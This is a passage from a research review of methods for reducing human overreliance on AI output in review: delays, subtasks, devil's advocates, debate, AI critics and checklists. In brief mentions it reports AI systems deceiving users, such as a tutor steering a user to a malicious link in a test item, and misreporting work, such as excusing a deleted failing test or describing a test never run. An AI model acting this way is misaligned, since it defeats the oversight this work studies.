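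With top-two assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. With subtasks, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them, and the person answered any for which the model's confidence was below 80%. The model then combined the answers into a final one. A third group answered the original questions without either kind of assistance but could search the internet and use other AI tools.

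| | AI's own answer right (46 questions) | AI's own answer wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of assistance | 43.5% correct | 19.3% correct | 28.4% correct |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with top-two assistance did about as well as the model. Xu and colleagues conclude that this assistance causes overreliance, because it significantly improved accuracy only where the AI was right. The percentages alone are weak evidence for that. On questions the AI got wrong, people scored 5.3 points higher with top-two assistance, though this could be chance. The improvement was about 12 points larger where the AI was right, but the published confidence intervals imply that this difference could be anywhere from roughly −2 to 26 points.

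People adopted one of the AI's two suggestions 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were correct 22.0% of the time, and people who didn't were correct 28.9% of the time. The 22.0% is above zero probably because the second suggestion was sometimes right. Xu and colleagues also found questions on which people seemed to anchor on the first suggestion and disregard a correct second one. Varying the order of the two suggestions could test this.

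Top-two assistance worked best when it made checking easier. When a question was about a long story, a suggested answer gave people something specific to look for in the text. The assistance worked badly on tedious questions, where a careful person could have found the answer but accepting a wrong suggestion was easier. Both patterns fit the cost-benefit account.

The overall result for subtasks combines very different results by type of question. On 20 factual questions, mostly ones that required several separate lookups, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with subtasks and 45% without. On 12 advanced science questions, it was right 8% of the time with subtasks and 50% without. All 17 deception questions came out wrong. In one of these, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while talking about gardening. The model split the conversation into ten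 subtasks about weeds, plants and cats, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

Without the deception questions, the results for each question type work out to an overall accuracy for individual answers of 31% with subtasks, 33% with the top two answers and 25% with neither. A better set of subtasks might therefore make the method competitive. But these scores don't measure only human judgement, because the model wrote the final answer. On the long-text questions, accuracy was 37.5% without subtasks and 62.5% with them, but the model had answered nearly all the subtasks itself and also scored 62.5% when it worked alone.

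The comparison also can't show whether subtasks prevent overreliance by hiding the AI's answers, because Xu and colleagues say in one place that participants did not see these answers but elsewhere describe a screen that displayed them. The safer conclusion is that someone has to check whether the smaller questions cover the original one, and that the reviewer should keep the final decision.

### When is the extra time worth it?

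An organisation can estimate the price of a delay or an extra step with a simple formula:

minutes per error prevented = extra minutes per output ÷ (share of outputs that are wrong × fall in the share of errors accepted)

Suppose a 30-second wait per output reduces the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept from 40% to 30%. If 20% of the outputs are wrong, preventing one error takes 25 minutes of waiting. If only 2% are wrong, it takes more than four hours, which may still be reasonable if the error is a missed cancer. Any correct outputs that reviewers reject because of the wait also count against it.

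Applying the extra step only to doubtful outputs would take less time, but it requires a reliable way to identify them. On one set of 191 mixed questions, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On the deception questions, every measure of confidence did little better than chance. Applying the step selectively would have missed many of the errors there, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

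The case for answer first is strongest when the answer is short, the reviewer can judge the evidence unaided and a mistake is serious, as when grading a scan. The method also records disagreements, which the organisation can send to a second person. In the diabetes experiment, this would have sent on all 203 cases in which the participant was right and the AI was wrong. But it would also have sent on the 481 cases in which the AI was right and the participant was wrong, so the second person would have had to review about a third of all answers.

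A fixed wait is harder to justify, because it takes the same time on every output and doesn't require the reviewer to do anything. In the used-car experiment, people had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds and still accepted most of the wrong advice. The experiment's rule didn't delay the advice, but the result suggests that time alone is not enough.

Splitting up the work is worthwhile when someone can check each part separately and the parts together answer the original question. A reviewer can check the amounts, dates and citations in an LLM's summary separately, and links to the sources make this easy. But these checks don't show whether the summary left out something important. To judge that, the reviewer needs a separate step that considers the whole file, ideally before reading the summary.

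## Does adversarial review help?

Adversarial review assigns a person or a model to argue against the output or find faults in it. Unlike a forced wait, an objector can show the reviewer what might be wrong. However, an objector may also attack correct output because objecting is the assigned job.

### Who raises the objection?

An organisation can tell a colleague to object, and if that colleague reads the claim file, they may notice the plumber's note or know from experience what a slow leak looks like. But Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, cite earlier research showing that assigned objections can lack authenticity and threaten the objector's acceptance in the group. People can easily dismiss an objection when they know the colleague was required to make it.

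A model can instead write arguments against the output for the reviewer to read. This puts nobody's standing at risk, and it may suggest a possibility that the reviewer hadn't considered. But the arguments aren't evidence of an error, because the model could write the same ones about a correct output. If it writes that €8,400 "seems high for this kind of damage", the claims handler still has to open the invoice to learn that the right figure is €4,800.

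In a third arrangement, a separate model checks the work first and gives the human a list of faults. If the model has access to the file, it can point to the exact invoice. Invented faults can waste the handler's time, but a short or empty list may be more dangerous. The handler may take it as clearance and stop looking, as the radiology readers seem to have done with unmarked cancers.

### Devil's advocates in group decisions

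Lee and colleagues tested an LLM devil's advocate on 48 people in 12 groups of four. Three members of each group acted as seniors who could award extra pay to the fourth, a junior. The groups chose a contract partner and an employee to promote, once in an ordinary group chat and once with GPT-4o posting a counterargument after about every eight messages.

With the counterarguments, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. The latter rose most among juniors, from 4.08 to 4.96. Reported workload and psychological safety, meaning how safe people felt to speak up, changed too little to rule out chance. The tasks offered a stable, an ambitious and a compromise option, none of which was the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups decided better. Hearing objections might make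 people happier with a bad decision, because they feel they have considered everything.

A larger experiment by the same team tested a way to protect people who disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 96 people in 24 groups. In one version, juniors could send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI wrote its own counterarguments, satisfaction increased, as in the earlier experiment.

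Another experiment is closer to the review of AI output because its groups assessed an AI's recommendations. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, added a second AI to challenge the discussion. According to Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, participants found the second AI useful for developing appropriate trust in the recommendations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the groups accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

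The evidence on accuracy is better for LLM facilitation, which generally means helping a discussion along, for instance by prompting quieter members, without having to oppose anyone. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups (33%) reached the correct decision without a facilitator. With each of two versions of an LLM facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (57%) did. The improvement is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009 for the two versions together). Some of the benefit of a devil's advocate might therefore come from getting people to share what they know, rather than from the objections themselves. To isolate the value of objecting, researchers would need to compare a devil's advocate with a facilitator on tasks that have a right answer.

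### Reading arguments for both answers

AI safety researchers study a harder version of the reviewer's problem, called scalable oversight, in which people check models that know more than they do. One proposed method is debate, where two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person judges. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser, but that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Reviewers at work usually know that their AI is right more often than that, which gives them a reason to defer to it.

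Recchia and colleagues tested a simple form of debate under these more realistic conditions. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5's own answer was right on three of the four. Participants answered alone, questioned the model in a chat and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

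People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. But reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on those it got right. The model got a quarter of the questions wrong, so if the arguments made no difference on the rest, the 4-point overall gap implies a gain of about 16 points on that quarter.

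This would be a real improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence is tentative. The comparison was exploratory, and people who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general, which could also reflect a lower threshold for objecting. They also doubted the model more, although it was usually right, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

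In 72 cases, someone answered correctly even though the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of them, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the chat. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

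### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people internet access and much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone first saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

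The list didn't improve accuracy: people were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Accepting every answer unread would have scored slightly higher than either group. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to guide a non-expert's research well.

One Lojban example shows how a check can be accurate but useless. Participants had to choose between two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 suggested checking the words for "At the funeral, I", but the translations differed only in the verb. Someone who confirmed the opening words might feel surer of GPT-4's choice without learning anything about which translation was right.

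After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because people may have treated support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. The topics were also hard, so people may sometimes have misunderstood what they found. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people the same documents with and without the AI's answer.

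Another ten people did the research without any AI and scored 73% on average. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is the pattern to expect if seeing GPT-4's answers pulls both strong and weak researchers towards its score of 75%.

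Both studies used models from 2023. A newer critic might suggest better questions, but a newer author might make errors that are harder to find. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than when they consulted a leading model that chose its own answer.

### Should a critic give a verdict?

A fact-checking experiment suggests that reviewers may do better with evidence than with an opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several forms of AI assistance on claims where the model had low confidence. When the assistant showed only the evidence it had found, alongside search results, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the model got right. On claims the model got wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. No other form of assistance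 raised accuracy on the claims the model got right without lowering it on those it got wrong.

An AI critic of the insurance summary might therefore help most by showing the €4,800 invoice next to the €8,400 figure and leaving the judgement to the handler. The experiment covered only claims on which the model had low confidence, so it doesn't show whether evidence alone would help with errors the model makes confidently.

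Suh and colleagues propose that LLMs challenge the explanations other AI systems give for their decisions, instead of turning them into smooth prose. For example, if a system explains that it refused a loan because of the applicant's income, the LLM could suggest other explanations, look for signs of bias, or show how a small change in income would reverse the decision. Suh and colleagues cite a 306-person experiment by He and colleagues, in which fluent answers from an LLM assistant led people to trust wrong predictions about loans.

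This is a proposal with example prompts, and Suh and colleagues say it still needs testing. One prompt has the LLM ask users who disagree with a prediction whether they have overlooked something. This could even increase overreliance, because a loan officer who has correctly spotted an error might give in. The LLM would need to challenge agreement with the AI at least as often as disagreement.

### From OpenAI's critic to current code reviewers

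OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so their main contribution was to filter out false objections.

Later results were mixed. In the experiment with 29 developers, starting from GPT-4's review didn't help them find more of the planted faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones. Pull requests also took longer to close.

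AI reviewers have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 open-source changes, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer in February 2026 identified the bug in its top five comments in 47.7% of cases, and the best in July did so in 71.9%. The July model, Claude Opus 5, also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after merging the change. Those bugs had got past whatever review the change received, so this is good evidence that an AI critic can give a human reviewer new information.

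But a reviewer who receives five comments, one of which identifies the known bug, still has to check the other four. Some may describe other real faults and some may be false objections, and the percentage of known bugs caught doesn't distinguish between the two. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find. In some cases the AI reviewers missed bugs because they relied on a misleading description of the change.

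Outside software, an AI that checks first can help even if people follow some of its mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked the requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. People working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. People who used the assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more accuracy from the correct ones than they lost by accepting some wrong ones. The assistant recommended answers rather than being assigned to object, so the result supports checking by a separate model more than adversarial argument.

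### The critic as a new anchor

The main objection to adversarial review is that it may replace one anchor with another. A handler who reads "this cost looks too high" before opening the file may stop anchoring on the original figure of €8,400 but start looking for reasons to pay less, which would introduce an error if that figure was right.

LLM reviewers are also influenced by earlier opinions, which matters when one model's review feeds into the next. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the acceptance threshold. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a supposed earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below 4, so it carried no information about quality.

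Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included the text's previous score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. The effect was weakest for code review, at about 0.05 points across the models. The prompt also gave the attempt number, which showed that the text had already failed, so part of the effect may come from that rather than from the score.

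Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which an older model had sorted into three categories, 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 classified 48 of those 222 correctly when it didn't see the old label, but only 25 when it did.

However, hiding the old label didn't make GPT-4.1 a good critic. Its answers disagreed with 34% of the wrong labels and 24% of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.3. Telling it to reason step by step raised the number of wrong labels it corrected from 48 to 82, but also raised the number of right labels it changed or failed to confirm from 52 to 70. That is a net gain when half the labels are wrong, but among 1,000 labels of which 100 are wrong, the same rates would give about 15 more corrections and 74 more new mistakes.

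Warning the model to ignore earlier judgements had mixed results. On the company's correctly labelled messages, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. But when the model scored a summary from 0 to 5, the warning didn't reduce the effect of the earlier score, and step-by-step reasoning increased that effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant earlier scores where the workflow allows. The equivalent for human review is hiding the critic's opinion until the reviewer has formed their own.

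### False reassurance and false alarms

A critic's approval can be more misleading than its objections. Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in *Trusting the Tool*, with LLMs that look for security flaws using static analysis (software that inspects code without running it). They gave the models faulty functions and their repaired versions, along with true or false notes about the code. The false notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check existed or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

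One DeepSeek model found 75% of the faulty functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. But it correctly cleared more of the repaired functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it then found. Across eleven model configurations, false assurances lowered fault detection by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

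The DeepSeek model disputed false assurances in 28% of its ordinary reviews, but refuted 76% of them when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately. This fits the effort explanation of automation bias better than the trust explanation, although it may also be harder to establish that a check is missing than that one exists.

In tests of remedies, rewording assurances as claims that still needed verification raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance didn't help.

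A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checked every note against the code, and a second call reviewed the function with the refuted notes marked as wrong. On 300 unseen pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. A second model improved by only 6 points, which could be chance. In earlier tests, marking the refuted notes as wrong helped more than removing them without saying so.

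During verification, the DeepSeek model also raised false objections, refuting 45% of the true warnings. A general instruction to reconsider can have a similar effect. In a small preliminary test, Liu and Gao asked the model to revisit its verdicts in light of the concerns raised, and it changed seven. Five of the new verdicts wrongly described a repaired function as faulty.

### Errors that author and critic share

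A critic from the same model family as the author may share its knowledge gaps. If an LLM misunderstands an accounting rule when writing a summary, another copy may make the same mistake when checking it. LLM judges can also favour output from their own family, which is why Yang and colleagues used judges from three companies and took the majority vote.

A critic from the same model family as the author can raise the right doubt about an answer and still fail to prevent the error. When GPT-4 had answered wrongly in Recchia's second study, experts judged that at least one of its own suggested questions was likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. But the useful questions were often outnumbered by unhelpful ones, and participants didn't benefit from the list.

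Using another company's model may reduce the overlap, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In Liu and Gao's replication with seven new models from four companies, false assurances influenced six of the models more than false alarms did. A critic may also miss a fault for reasons unrelated to what the author knows. Recchia and colleagues cite research by Sinha and colleagues (2025) in which models often failed to disprove subtly wrong programs even when they could write correct ones.

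None of these experiments directly compares same-family and different-family critics on an author model's own mistakes. An organisation could make this comparison by counting how many known errors from the model it uses each critic catches, and how often each objects to correct output. It should choose the critic that adds most to what its human reviewers already find, which may not be the critic that scores highest on its own.

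### What experiments on models can show about people

Experiments on models show directly how an AI reviewer may fail, which matters to anyone who relies on one. Researchers can also change one sentence in a prompt and repeat the test thousands of times, so these experiments are an easy way to choose which methods to try on people.

Tests on LLMs can't show how large an effect will be in people. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a study by Cheung and colleagues (2025) in which a change of wording in moral decisions shifted LLMs' responses by 45% and people's by 5%. A model also doesn't get tired or worry about contradicting a senior colleague. Human reviewers might check the first few false alarms carefully and then start ignoring them. Separate calls to a model can't show that change.

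People and models may also accept assurances for different reasons. Liu and Gao compare their results with human automation bias, but acknowledge that the models may accept assurances because training has made them agreeable. Accountability for missed faults might change a person's behaviour without changing a model's.

The difference between assurances and alarms is still worth testing on human reviewers. Researchers could give developers the same code with a true note, a false assurance or a false alarm from an AI critic, and record which lines the developers read and what they decide. If people also stop looking once they get an assurance, review tools should list what the critic checked and did not check instead of making general statements such as "no problems found".

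## Do checklists help?

A checklist is a list of points that a reviewer must consider before approving an output. It can make the reviewer look at parts they would otherwise skip, set the order of review, and require evidence on each point. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research in which developers often relied on familiar patterns or recent experience when assessing unfamiliar code. With a checklist written in advance, the review depends less on what the reviewer happens to think of at the time.

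For the insurance summary, a checklist might require the handler to compare every amount with the latest invoice and search the file for any cause of damage that the policy excludes. The first check would expose the €8,400, and the second would lead to the plumber's note. But if the customer had already claimed for the same floor last year, neither check would reveal it, because a checklist covers only the faults its author thought of.

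The order of the items can matter too. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers read either a program's tests or the program itself first. Those who started with the tests found more defects in the tests than the other reviewers did, and the same share of the defects in the program.

Most checklists contain questions about the output. Others contain questions about bias, such as whether the first figure someone saw has influenced their estimate. Only checklists about the output have had much controlled testing.

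### Security checklists

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. Of the reviewers, 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had written the code and planted two security flaws in it. If a database request failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

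One group received no special instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of these also had a checklist to work through. One list had 22 items, and the other had seven, all relevant to the code.

| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
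| Instruction and 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7 items | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but its counts (28 of 41) give 68%. Its headline claim that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a flaw is based on an odds ratio. The share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect for one instruction.

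The instruction told people what to look for, which a notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't do. Several participants who didn't get the instruction said they had focused on other things, such as code structure. But participants told by researchers to look for security problems could also infer that there were some. The effect would probably be smaller in a job where reviewers read the instruction every day and most changes are safe. The analysis also leaves out false alarms, so part of the gain could come from reviewers objecting more readily.

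Adding a checklist to the instruction produced no reliable improvement. For the MD5 flaw, the short list's advantage was 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −13 to 28), so a useful benefit remains possible. Some people said a checklist helped them, including one who noticed the logged password only after reading the relevant item and going back to the code. Others had the relevant item on their list but lacked the knowledge to use it, including one who had considered MD5 a good choice.

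Older experiments also disagree. Braz and colleagues cite one by Oladele and Adedayo in which students with a checklist found more issues than students without one and raised half as many false alarms, which would be a gain in sensitivity. Three other studies found no significant difference between reading with and without a checklist.

### Step-by-step guidance

A stricter checklist leads the reviewer through its items. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of reviewing code among 67 developers from an outsourcing company in India. One group had no guidance, another had an 18-item checklist beside the code, and the third had a guided version of the same checklist. The guided version highlighted one class or method (a section of the program) at a time, showed the relevant items, and required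 an answer before the reviewer could move on.

Everyone reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor.

| | No guidance (29 people) | Checklist (23) | Guided checklist (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change: share of 3 faults found | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A: share of 9 faults found | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B: share of 10 faults found | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
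| Total minutes (mean) | 51 | 52 | 82 |
| Total minutes (median) | 42 | 46 | 53 |

These scores are so low that we can infer little from the experiment about competent reviewers. On each change, at least half of every group found no faults. Most participants had little experience of code review, and many couldn't answer basic questions about what the code did. The guided list's advantage on the small change was statistically significant in one analysis but disappeared when the researchers controlled for stress, review time and other factors. The evidence for the ordinary checklist's advantage on large change B was weak.

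Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that strict guidance suits short reviews but becomes a burden in long ones, because it stops reviewers from choosing their own approach. This is plausible, since *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed highly regarded reviewers at work and found that they adapted their approach to each change. They usually built up some context first, and they compared the code with the solution they had expected.

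Guidance has worked better for debugging. In *Explicit Programming Strategies* (2019), developers who followed set steps made significantly more progress in debugging than those who chose their own approach. On a design task, they wrote more tests but didn't meet significantly more of the requirements. Someone who is debugging starts from a visible failure, whereas a reviewer doesn't know whether there is a fault to find.

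Both checklist experiments used human-written code, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated them on AI-written code. Each checklist also had an item for every planted fault, an advantage real checklists don't have. The experiments therefore can't show whether a checklist makes people miss faults that aren't on it.

### Checklists about bias

A question like "Am I biased?" is hard for a reviewer to answer. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject a code change attributed to a woman or an automated program than one attributed to a man. Participants said the author's gender hadn't influenced them. They admitted a bias against machine-written code but justified it by calling the code too complex, although a person had written the code attributed to the program.

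A checklist may work better if the person who designs the review answers it. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, adapted a 12-item checklist for business decisions to crowdsourcing, where many online workers label data for small payments. The person who sets the task fills it in, preferably before collecting any data. The questions include whether workers might focus too much on a reference point and whether the task shows them other people's opinions.

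An insurer could ask the same questions about its review screen. If handlers see the LLM's amount before they open the invoice, the answer to the anchoring question is yes, and the insurer can change the screen without relying on handlers to notice their own bias. But Draws and colleagues support the list with a case study and an analysis of published research, not a controlled comparison of tasks designed with and without it.

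Adding questions can also do harm. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), on crowdsourced fact-checking, recommends bias checklists but warns against tools that add mental work without a benefit. One example is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that measures whether people question their first answer. Scores were unrelated to how well people judged the truth of statements.

### Prototypes for code reviewers

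In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) built several aids into a mock-up of a code review tool to counter confirmation bias and decision fatigue, the inattention and impulsiveness that come from making many decisions in a short time. One aid offered advice on writing constructive comments, with a template for stating the problem, why it matters and how to solve it. Another let reviewers search for code examples or ask an expert. A third led them through the code author's explanations of each change before the review began.

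Three people tried early versions of the guide and five others tried the final one. They liked the guide, and nobody skipped a change while using it. Most early users avoided asking an expert, often because they didn't want to annoy a senior colleague. An early form had three empty fields to encourage several solutions, but people filled in only one, and some felt overwhelmed.

These tests measured usability and acceptance. Jetzen and colleagues didn't count the faults people found, and they left the psychological effects for later work, so their suggestion that the aids help prevent biased behaviour is still a hypothesis. They also noted that the guide could bias reviewers' comments. This risk seems greater if the explanations come from the LLM that wrote the code, because reviewers would read its account of every change before judging any.

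### Detecting bias from behaviour

Software might detect signs of bias and prompt the reviewer only when needed. Alebachew and Brown propose training a model on where reviewers look, how they move through the code and what they decide. Their proposal focuses on prejudice against the supposed author of the code, and they had no results when they published it.

Earlier results give little reason to expect a reliable alarm soon. Alebachew and Brown describe a study in which Boonprakong and colleagues recorded eye movements, skin conductance and brain activity while people read statements that agreed or disagreed with their opinions. The best classifier was right 55.27% of the time, compared with 50.04% for always guessing the more common category.

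Suppose a detector correctly classified 55% of biased reviews and 55% of unbiased ones. If 100 of 1,000 reviews were biased, it would flag 55 of them, along with 405 of the 900 unbiased reviews. Only 12% of its flags would be correct, so reviewers would soon learn to ignore them.

### GitHub's guide to AI-written code

GitHub publishes an eight-step guide to reviewing AI-written code. It cites no experiments, but other research bears on some of its advice.

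| GitHub's advice | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Run tests and automatic code checks first | Tests can expose faulty behaviour, but most issues that reviewers raise concern how easy the code is to understand and change |
| Check that the change fits the project's needs and design | Expert reviewers usually start by building context, but this is an observation, not a test of the advice |
| Look for invented functions, ignored constraints and deleted tests | A specific security instruction helped reviewers of human-written code |
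| Use checklists to cover functionality, security and maintainability | Mixed results, all from human-written material |
| Consider having an AI agent review drafts before people do | AI reviewers can find bugs that people missed, but an automated review may narrow a person's search |

None of this evidence tests the guide itself. The advice to check that new software packages exist also lacks a direct test, but it is easy to defend because LLMs can invent package names and a reviewer can look one up in a minute.

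The advice on deleted tests is also specific, because the diff shows whether a test was deleted. But one of GitHub's sample prompts asks the AI to explain why it deleted a failing test. The AI may give a convincing excuse, so before asking, the reviewer should find out what behavior the test checked and whether the program still behaves that way.

A checklist that reads "Functionality, security, maintainability" is much weaker because it lists three topics without specifying what the reviewer should do or when they have done enough.

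### Rewriting "check error handling"

The item "check error handling" has the same weakness. A reviewer of the code in Braz's experiment would see that the program catches a database error and logs it. They could reasonably tick the item, even though the log entry is the security flaw.

A better item would require an observed result:

> For each database request in this change, use an invented user and make the request fail in a test environment. First write down what the log should contain, then paste in what it does contain. If you could not run the test, write "not run".

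A reviewer who registers a user with the password "kettle-42" and then finds "kettle-42" in the log has direct evidence that the code logs passwords. The new wording mainly addresses confirmation bias. A reviewer who expects the code to be sound can take the presence of an error handler as proof that it is, but this test can prove them wrong. The test can also prevent an omission error, because the reviewer runs it whether or not an AI tool has flagged the line.

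The wording follows two rules that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues took from earlier research: an item should require a specific answer and state which parts of the code it applies to. The test might take ten minutes, so a team could reserve it for changes that handle personal data.

This item wouldn't expose the MD5 flaw, because the program appears to work normally. To catch the flaw, the checklist has to supply the knowledge the reviewer lacks, with an item such as "Name the method that protects stored passwords and find it on the company's approved list." No experiment has tested either wording.

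### Ticking, length and answers from the AI

A ticked box doesn't prove that the reviewer did the check. Braz and colleagues warned participants who left items unanswered, but a few still ignored the checklist or read it only after their review. A pasted test log is harder to fake, though a reviewer could copy an old one. A team can discourage this by rerunning a few randomly chosen tests from the log.

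Long checklists encourage reviewers to tick items mechanically. The OWASP security checklist that Braz and colleagues adapted has 78 items, while the literature they cite recommends no more than a page. Their seven-item list did not do reliably better than the 22-item one, so shortening a list may not be enough. Repeating a list also takes time. Checking ten items for each of 20 methods means 200 checks, or 50 minutes at 15 seconds each.

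Braz and colleagues imagined that software might one day tailor a checklist to each code change. An LLM can now draft one, but it may leave out a problem it failed to notice in the code. A model made this kind of omission when it split a suspicious conversation into questions about gardening. A team should therefore keep some fixed items that the LLM can't remove.

Letting the LLM fill in the answers is riskier. "Errors handled: yes" is then only a claim from the system under review, and the faulty automated checklist in the cockpit shows how readily people can act on such a claim. Software can still do the tedious part by making the database request fail and attaching the log for a person to read. The log should come directly from the test system, because an LLM can describe a test it never ran. A person should also confirm every "not applicable", because a wrong one means the check is skipped.

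## How are several methods combined?

A combined strategy uses two or more mitigation methods in the same review process. Combining methods is attractive because each method alone leaves many errors in place, and different methods miss different errors. For example, links to sources can expose a wrong figure in the insurance summary, while a search of the whole file can reveal a document the summary left out. However, every added step takes time, and one step can undo the benefit of another.

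### Choosing, placing and ordering the methods

A sensible combination of methods starts from the errors that reviewers miss and why they miss them. In the insurance file, the handler may accept €8,400 because finding the invoice is tedious, give too high an estimate because they saw the wrong figure first, or never learn about the slow leak. These failures need different remedies, and adding a second warning would only address the same cause as the first.

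Each remedy should then come before the bias it targets can affect the handler's judgment. The handler has to make an independent estimate before seeing the AI's figure, while a step that forces a check belongs just before the handler clicks "approve". Similarly, for code review, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on AI coding systems, recommends interrupting the decision to accept when a superficial check is likely and a mistake would be serious, instead of adding small obstacles to every earlier step.

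The order matters because the reviewer can't forget what an earlier step revealed. For the insurance file, a combined review might run as follows:

1. Before opening the summary, the handler notes the total on the latest invoice and any cause of damage that the policy might exclude.
2. The handler reads the summary, follows the links to the sources, and marks anything that differs from the notes.
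3. The handler records a provisional decision and only then sees an AI critic's objections.
4. Before approving, the handler names the document that supports the amount and the strongest evidence against payment.

If the handler read the critic's report first, it could become the new anchor or give false reassurance. In the order above, the handler reads the objections after forming an opinion, can test the opinion against them, and may become less attached to it.

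The wording of the last step also matters. Anyone can answer yes to "Have you reviewed this?" For a change to access rules, Jarmak suggests asking instead which boundary changed and which refused request shows that the boundary still holds. Reviewers can still get these questions wrong, but they are harder to answer without looking at the change.

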